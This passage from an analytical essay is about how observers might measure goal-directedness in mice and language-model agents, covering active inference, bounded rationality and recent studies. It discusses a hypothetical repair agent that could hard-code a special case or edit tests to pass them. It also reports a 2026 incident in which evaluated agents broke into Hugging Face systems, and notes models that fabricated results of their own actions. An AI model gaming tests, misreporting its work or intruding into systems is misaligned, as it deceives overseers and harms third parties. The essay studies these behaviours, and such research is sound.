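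It wouldn't be evidence for active inference over bounded rationality, because bounded rationality predicts the same 85 and 61 per cent when utility equals the logarithm of the preference prior and β = 1. To distinguish the two, she would need a task where one action is more informative than the other, like the lizard's choice between paths.

### Does relativity make the scores empty?

All these tests depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They allow that such scores may still be useful in practice.

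One of their examples is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so nobody could distinguish a search from random wandering, and MEG gives the mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese. This isn't a serious problem, because a score of zero means only that the grid provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. Getting that evidence would require a grid with cheese in it.

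Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It might be aware only of looking for something yellow. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals, for instance by offering white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other. However, she can always think of a finer distinction that she hasn't tested, so she can establish only that one goal predicts the mouse's behavior better than the others on her list.

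Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, the observer must model what each expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This limits where anyone can apply MEG, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. The paper says that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

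Looking inside a system doesn't obviously avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. But the experiment is evidence against only one crude method. Part of their point is that networks with quite different weights can do the same job, but a method that examined what the weights compute might still succeed.

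Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They hold that agency is relative to a frame of prior commitments. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. A thermostat is adaptive only in the first sense, and much of the disagreement about whether it is an agent comes from this ambiguity. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

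A quantity can be relative to a frame and still be a matter of fact. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and 50 would be wrong in both frames. Similarly, the observer chooses which outcome to score, but the score depends on the mouse's behaviour. The mouse that always goes left scores zero for cheese and 0.69 for being on the left.

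The comparison with physics fails in one respect, because nobody has a general rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other, so choosing the frame after the journey does no harm. But an observer who chooses the frame for judging agency after seeing the behaviour can choose the verdict too. When the triangle turned round halfway to a balloon, allowing it to change goals reversed the result. An observer who had allowed this from the start could count the path as strong evidence of an agent, but one who allowed it only after seeing the triangle turn would need to test that assumption on another path.

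## Judging whether a language-model agent is goal-directed

To score how goal-directed a mouse is, an observer has to choose an outcome, a default and some rival explanations before the mouse moves. For a language-model agent, she also has to decide what counts as part of the agent, and several people will already have written down goals for it.

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to repair its discount calculation. A program starts a text record with the written task. From this record, the language model computes a probability for every possible next word. The program draws one word according to these probabilities and adds it to the record. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer record, and the process repeats until a command is complete. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record, and the model continues from there.

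### Which thing persists

The free-energy principle describes things that persist, and this arrangement contains at least four of them.

- The *weights* are the numbers that training fixed inside the model. They can last for years, but nothing in a session changes them. They are the same whether the shop's tests pass or fail, so an observer can't label them with a belief about the shop's software.
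- A *session* lasts from the task to the final message. Its record only grows and never returns to an earlier state, so it has no steady-state density. The path-based version of the principle counts its most likely path as preferred. If the agent usually gives up on difficult repairs, then it prefers giving up.
- The *model with its tools* includes the files that the agent edits. A repaired file is then a change in the agent itself, and not something it has done to its surroundings.
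- The *deployed service* includes thousands of sessions, the computers that run them, and perhaps the staff who restart those computers after a crash. The service does return to characteristic states after a disturbance. But those states concern response times and running costs, and they tell us nothing about what the shop's session is trying to do.

An observer could also treat several sessions that exchange messages as one system. Her claim that "the AI" prefers something is therefore incomplete until she says which system she means.

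Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, uses free-energy theory to argue that mainstream AI models may contain no coherent agent at the scale where people see intelligence. He argues that random variation in the parts of a living body helps generate action, whereas a digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such variation. This is in tension with the path-integral paper, which derives purposeful-looking action by assuming that a system's own fluctuations are negligible. A digital agent can meet that assumption better than any animal. Kiefer asks whether a system cares about anything, and he expects simulated agents to exploit loopholes in their rewards even if they care about nothing. The shop therefore can't use his conclusion to predict what its agent will do to the discount code.

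### Where the text record belongs

If an observer treats the session as the system, its internal states are the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes the record. The words the model writes are the active states, and the shop's files are external states. The free-energy principle applies here by analogy, because its equations describe continuous change and a language model works in steps. The observer still has to decide which kind of state the text record is.

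Each word the model writes goes into the record, which then affects the activations. If she counts the record as sensory, the agent's outputs reach its internal states only through its senses, which is the pattern of influence that defines a strange particle. Different records almost always produce different activations, so the one-to-one condition probably holds too, which would make the session the kind of particle that Friston and colleagues associate with agency.

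She could equally call the record the agent's memory and count it as internal. Each word the model writes would then change an internal state directly, so the agent wouldn't be strange. External states may not act on internal ones directly, so results from the shop's files would have to arrive through an input buffer. Most software has such a buffer, and it would count as sensory.

The observer must also choose how to handle randomness, because a strange particle's own states must have negligible fluctuations, but the program draws each word at random. She could make the program always take the most probable word, which would change the agent's behaviour, or count the random numbers as another sensory input, which would change only her description. Whether the agent counts as a strange particle can therefore depend on how she sorts its parts, even when it writes exactly the same commands.

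### Language models as active-inference agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) described a model's outputs as active states that then become part of its own sensory state. They compared the model to a person who can't tell her own actions from outside influences.

Kulveit and colleagues thought the language models of 2023 fitted active inference, except that a model hardly ever perceived the effects of its actions. Its words might appear on a web page that was later used to train another model, but developers trained a new model only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to close this feedback loop. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their own predictions, without anyone trying to make them more like agents.

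The gap has since narrowed, because the shop's agent gets the result of each command within seconds. But this feedback loop operates within a session and doesn't change the model's weights, whereas their prediction was mainly about loops in which a model's use feeds back into its training.

An agent that only tried to make its input predictable would also be useless for repairs. It would keep printing a file it had just written and never run tests whose results it couldn't foresee. As with the mouse in the dark room, a modeller has to add a preference prior.

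That prior can't come from text prediction alone. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) contrasts a language model, which predicts from past text and the statistics of language, with an animal, which must also predict future sensations that fit its steady-state distribution. The shop's session has no such distribution, so the modeller must take a preference from the task, the training or her own hypothesis.

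Engineers can instead build the preferences in. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes a multi-agent system in which beliefs are written as readable text and preferences are explicit. A designer's written preference is a good starting hypothesis about the system's goals, but someone still has to check whether the finished system acts on it. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) covers only machines with bodies and treats a closed loop of perception and action as their defining property, which the shop's agent shares even though it has no body.

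Applying active inference to an existing model raises a measurement problem. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) concerns when a reasoner should stop gathering cues, which depends on how uncertain it is about the reliability of its own expectations. The paper acknowledges that this uncertainty cannot be read from any layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so it uses behavioural signs instead and tests only the direction of the predicted effect. A positive result would support the prediction without showing that the network performs the calculation.

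### What an agent usually writes

Some physicists have come close to inferring a language model's preferences from its typical states. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. They then used the answers as new starting words and counted how often each word led to each of the others.

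Song and colleagues were looking for detailed balance, a condition in which transitions between any two states are equally frequent in both directions once the system has settled. Suppose a model is eight times as likely to go from word A to word B as from B to A. Under detailed balance, B is eight times as common as A in the long run, so its surprisal is lower by ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The "potential" that they assign to each word is then its surprisal, up to a constant and a scale, and they describe low-potential states as better from the agent's perspective.

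In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13. Both ended up around ATTITUDE, and Gemini moved back and forth between that and DISCIPLINE. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, enough to check 140 closed loops of three words, and the loops agreed with detailed balance within the measurement error.

The task was to write any new word that met the rule, and a model that keeps returning to the same few words is arguably bad at it. An observer who equates typical behavior with preferred behavior would still conclude that Claude wanted to write ATTITUDE.

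The same problem arose with an agent that proposed formulas to fit a set of data. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 of its steps and ordered the formulas by potential, using the ordering that the steps violated least. Of the steps that the agent was fairly likely to take, 70 per cent went to a formula with lower potential and 26 per cent to one with higher potential, so the ordering has some predictive value. But they point out that formulas with lower potential don't necessarily fit the data better. The potential describes the agent's habits, so an assessor who wants to know whether the agent is trying to fit the data has to specify that goal independently.

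### Four utilities for one agent

A bounded-rationality account of a language-model agent could take its utility from several sources. The first stage of training reduced a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word of existing text. A later stage of reinforcement learning probably rewarded the model for completing tasks. The utility could also come from the user's task or the developer's published statement of how the model should behave.

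On a routine repair, all four may favour the same action. To separate them, suppose the shop's instruction is to make all the tests pass without editing the test files, but one test wrongly requires a 10 per cent discount on £50 to give £44 instead of £45. Suppose also that the reward in training depended only on whether all the tests passed, that the developer wants correct code and honest reports, and that programmers in the training text usually just write the standard formula.

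| Utility | Choice it favours |
|---|---|
| Training loss | Write the standard formula and say nothing |
| Reward | Add a special case that returns £44, or edit the test |
| Written task | Add the special case |
| Developer's intent | Write the standard formula and report the faulty test |

For illustration, each favoured choice has a utility of 1 and the others 0, the default is uniform over the four choices, and β = 2. If the written task is the right utility, the agent adds the special case 71 per cent of the time and edits the test 10 per cent of the time. If the reward is the right utility, it does each 44 per cent of the time. If the reward hypothesis is true, 20 independent runs would on average favour it over the written task by about 3,000 to 1, whereas hundreds of routine repairs might not favour either hypothesis.

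As in the boat-racing game, "the reward" can mean either the recorded score or the purpose behind it. On either reading, the claim is that training has left the agent choosing as if that outcome mattered, even if it receives no reward after training.

A hypothesis based on training loss also becomes untestable if we define a word's utility as the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. The fit is then bound to be perfect, as it was when we solved for the mouse's utility. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this kind of goal, which is defined over a system's own outputs. Under this definition, β is 1 divided by the "temperature", a setting in many programs that makes the draws more or less random. To make the hypothesis testable, an assessor has to calculate the utility from the training text instead, because the model's behaviour can contradict that text.

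### Training on a known reward

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the choice rule on language models with a reward they chose themselves. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, two simplified tasks. In one it chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other it chose the next of twelve checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem. Each test or checkpoint carried a fixed reward, which the prompts never showed.

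An observer often has to guess a mouse's default policy, but Song and Zhu could measure their model's by drawing 4,096 answers from the original model at every starting point. They then trained the model with eight rounds of reinforcement learning. The choice rule predicts how each probability should change, using one fitted number per job for how much effect the training had. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics checkpoints.

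For the safety tests, the fitted inverse temperature rose from about 0.9 after the first round to about 7 after the eighth. (Song and Zhu use β for its reciprocal.) At 7, if one test is worth 0.1 more than another, its odds relative to the other are about twice what they would be under the default.

The hypothesis could have failed, since Song and Zhu had already fixed the reward and measured the default. The choice rule describes the best possible result of this kind of training, so a good fit shows that training moved the model's choices roughly as expected, but not that anything in the model represents the rewards. The effect weakened but persisted under six changes to the prompt. When Song and Zhu gave the physics job to the models they had trained on safety tests, the models' choices hardly changed, so the evidence supports a claim about the job a model was trained on, not about a general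 disposition.

In another experiment, which separates the two frameworks, Song and Zhu attached part of the reward to particular moves, so that the value of a test depended on which test came before it. They then estimated a single ranking of the tests from the model's choices, without using the rewards. As the move-based part of the reward grew, this ranking described the choices less well, and the correlation after the eighth round fell from 0.78 to 0.46. Training still improved the model at what it was rewarded for, raising the average reward, but describing the model as heading for preferred states became less accurate.

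### How far models use what they can do

A model that does badly at an assigned task may be unable to do better, or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

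In one task, a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest tower it can build. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Two blocks picked at random average 15 centimetres together. Suppose a model would average 16.8 centimetres if it measured as well as it can, but its towers actually average 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring would still score 1 if it did as well as it could.

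To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and unrelated passages from Wikipedia interrupted the task.

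The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued after measuring each once.

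The length of the text record didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of its estimated ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each one. But all eight models are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the results of their own actions.

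Bounded rationality suggests two explanations for the missing measurements. The model may have the goal of building a tall tower but weigh height against the effort of measuring, or it may have another goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, noting that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short, and say they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. An experimenter could learn more by having the software measure each block twenty times and report the averages. If the model then built the best tower, it would have been pursuing height all along and avoiding the measuring. To find out why it avoided measuring, she would need another test, perhaps one in which measuring made the record shorter.

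### Maps, plans and a useless key

A model can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through simulated grids towards a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. On the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

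Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average. 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

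That is plausible, but some agreement would arise by chance. On an open grid, about half of all moves bring the agent closer to a goal placed at random. Across all its moves, the model also agreed with the reconstructed grid only 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for the real one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to give a single square for each position when the model's own information is vaguer. Agreement rose when they allowed several candidate squares, though that also makes agreement easier.

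Another probe tested whether the model's activations encode plans. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, it predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. For longer sequences, it did best with activations from before the reasoning, but it still predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations do contain some information about later moves.

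It is less clear whether the model uses this information. Altering activations at a single layer didn't change its choices. Arghal and colleagues could change them only by altering every layer at once, at certain points in the text, and they regard the causal link as an open question. Failing to find a goal in the model would also be inconclusive. Rajcic and Søgaard describe research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task without representing the goal itself.

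The study's best evidence about an unassigned goal is how the model behaved around a key. In some grids the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

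If we treat the choice of path as a single decision and assume that the model would otherwise be equally likely to take either path, the hypothesis that it wants the key scores 0.06 nats out of a possible 0.69. The pull is weak, since a strong desire for keys would have made the model collect far more than 17 per cent of them once the door was gone. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. They could detect the pull because they had thought of keys beforehand and built grids in which wanting one would change the model's behaviour. We can't learn anything from the same runs about goals that would not have changed its behaviour in those grids.

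### Rival goals in a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A reader commenting on an investigator's post from Planned Obsolescence suggested instead that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task.

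These readings imply different things about what the agents would have done in other conditions. If an experimenter gave similar agents a full description of the scorer in a sealed simulation, those that wanted only to understand it would have no further reason to attack, while those that wanted a high score by any means might continue. The result would be evidence about the agents in the simulation, but about the July agents only to the extent that the two situations were alike.

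### What an assessor may assert

An assessor of the shop's agent can read the program and see which parts write to which, an advantage a biologist lacks. Once she has chosen the session as her system and decided where the text record belongs, she can judge from the software's design whether the session meets the free-energy principle's conditions on influence. Her conclusion would be equally true if the shop had asked the agent to break the discount calculation, so it can't support a claim about what the agent is trying to do.

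To claim under active inference that the agent has a preference, she needs to write down a prior before the runs. She might give "all tests pass" a probability of 0.9, add a model of what each command is likely to do, and predict how often the agent will choose the special case. If her prediction is more accurate on new tasks than those of her rival models, she may say that the agent acts as if it preferred passing tests, in conditions like the ones she tried.

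Bounded rationality lets her make much the same claim in terms of utility, but she has to state the utility, the default and the permitted range of β. For the default, she can run an earlier version of the model, or the same model without the task in its record. She could defensibly report that, over 200 repairs in which the instructions and the tests conflicted, the written task predicted the agent's choices better than the training reward did, by a stated number of nats per choice. She shouldn't extend this finding to other kinds of repair until she has tested some.

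Neither framework lets her say that the agent has no other goals. She can rule out particular ones, within limits, by creating situations in which the agent would act on them. If the agent never edits a test in 300 independent runs, she can be 95 per cent confident that it does so in less than 1 per cent of runs under those conditions. An agent that edits tests in an average of one run in 200 would still have a 22 per cent chance of passing that check, and in a busy service it would probably edit one soon.

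Observing the agent's choices isn't enough to support two further claims. To say that the agent represents a goal which guides its actions, the assessor would have to alter the supposed representation and see the choices change as predicted. To say that training gave the agent the goal, she would need records of the training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. The shop has no access to such records, so its assessor can say which goal predicts the agent's repairs but not how the agent came to have it.
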